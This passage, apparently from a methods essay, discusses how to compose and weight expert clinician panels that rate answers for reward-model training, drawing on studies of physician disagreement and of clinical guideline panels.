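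Borgohain and Mariathas also attribute only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments to the physician's identity. This figure mainly reflects how lenient each physician was overall, so it does not show that physicians are interchangeable. The 81.8% that remains after accounting for the physician and the criterion includes both differences in how physicians reacted to particular answers and ordinary inconsistency. The data cannot separate these differences from inconsistency because typically only two physicians judged each case, once each.

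Disagreement was more likely when a question lacked context or was ambiguous (odds ratio 2.55), but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer should therefore fix unclear test cases before recruiting raters from more specialties to resolve disagreements about them.

Studies of panels that write clinical guidelines provide better evidence that specialty matters. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes a review of 22 studies on how panel members' specialty or profession affected their judgments. Clinicians who performed a procedure tended to consider it appropriate in more situations. Five further studies compared single-discipline panels with mixed panels, and in all five the mixed panel made more conservative recommendations.

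Those studies show that a panel's mix of disciplines affects its decisions, but not which mix is right. The same problem arises in *Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development*, which compares two guidelines for irritable bowel syndrome based on the same data. A single-specialty panel wrote one guideline, and a mixed panel with patient involvement wrote the other. Some of their recommendations differed, though probably in part because the United States and Canada had approved different drugs.

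A school of thought is harder to verify than a specialty because there is no register or licence for it. The developer could ask candidates to state their outlook, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, and could also give them a set of test pairs and group those who answer alike.

Balancing can make even a very small panel more accurate if the categories predict clinicians' preferences well. In the earlier example, one clinician in five prefers disclaimers 90% of the time and the others 30%, so the true rate for the profession is 42%. Even with unlimited labels, a random panel of five has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With the same unlimited labels, a panel of four clinicians from the majority and one from the minority always gives 42%. If the categories capture only half of the variance between clinicians, balancing reduces the standard error to about 8 points.

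A panel of three cannot have a four-to-one split, but weights can correct for that. The developer could recruit two clinicians from the majority and one from the minority, then give each majority clinician 40% of the loss and the minority clinician 20%. The weighted rate is again 42%. This borrows the idea behind the soft panel, but it works only if each clinician is typical of their outlook. If the minority clinician has an unusual dislike of long answers, the reward model will learn that dislike as part of the minority's view.

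No published study appears to have tested whether balancing an expert panel by outlook makes a reward model more stable. Medical researchers have used a suitable design. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) used three separate nine-member panels, each with a mix of specialties, to judge when two medical procedures were appropriate. Comparing different kinds of panel would require more than three panels. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) used 16 groups, formed from 177 clinicians, to rate mental health treatments.

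A developer could test this by panel resampling, drawing some panels balanced by outlook and others at random from the same pool of experts. If the models trained on balanced panels differed from one another as much as those trained on random panels, the developer would have balanced the wrong trait.
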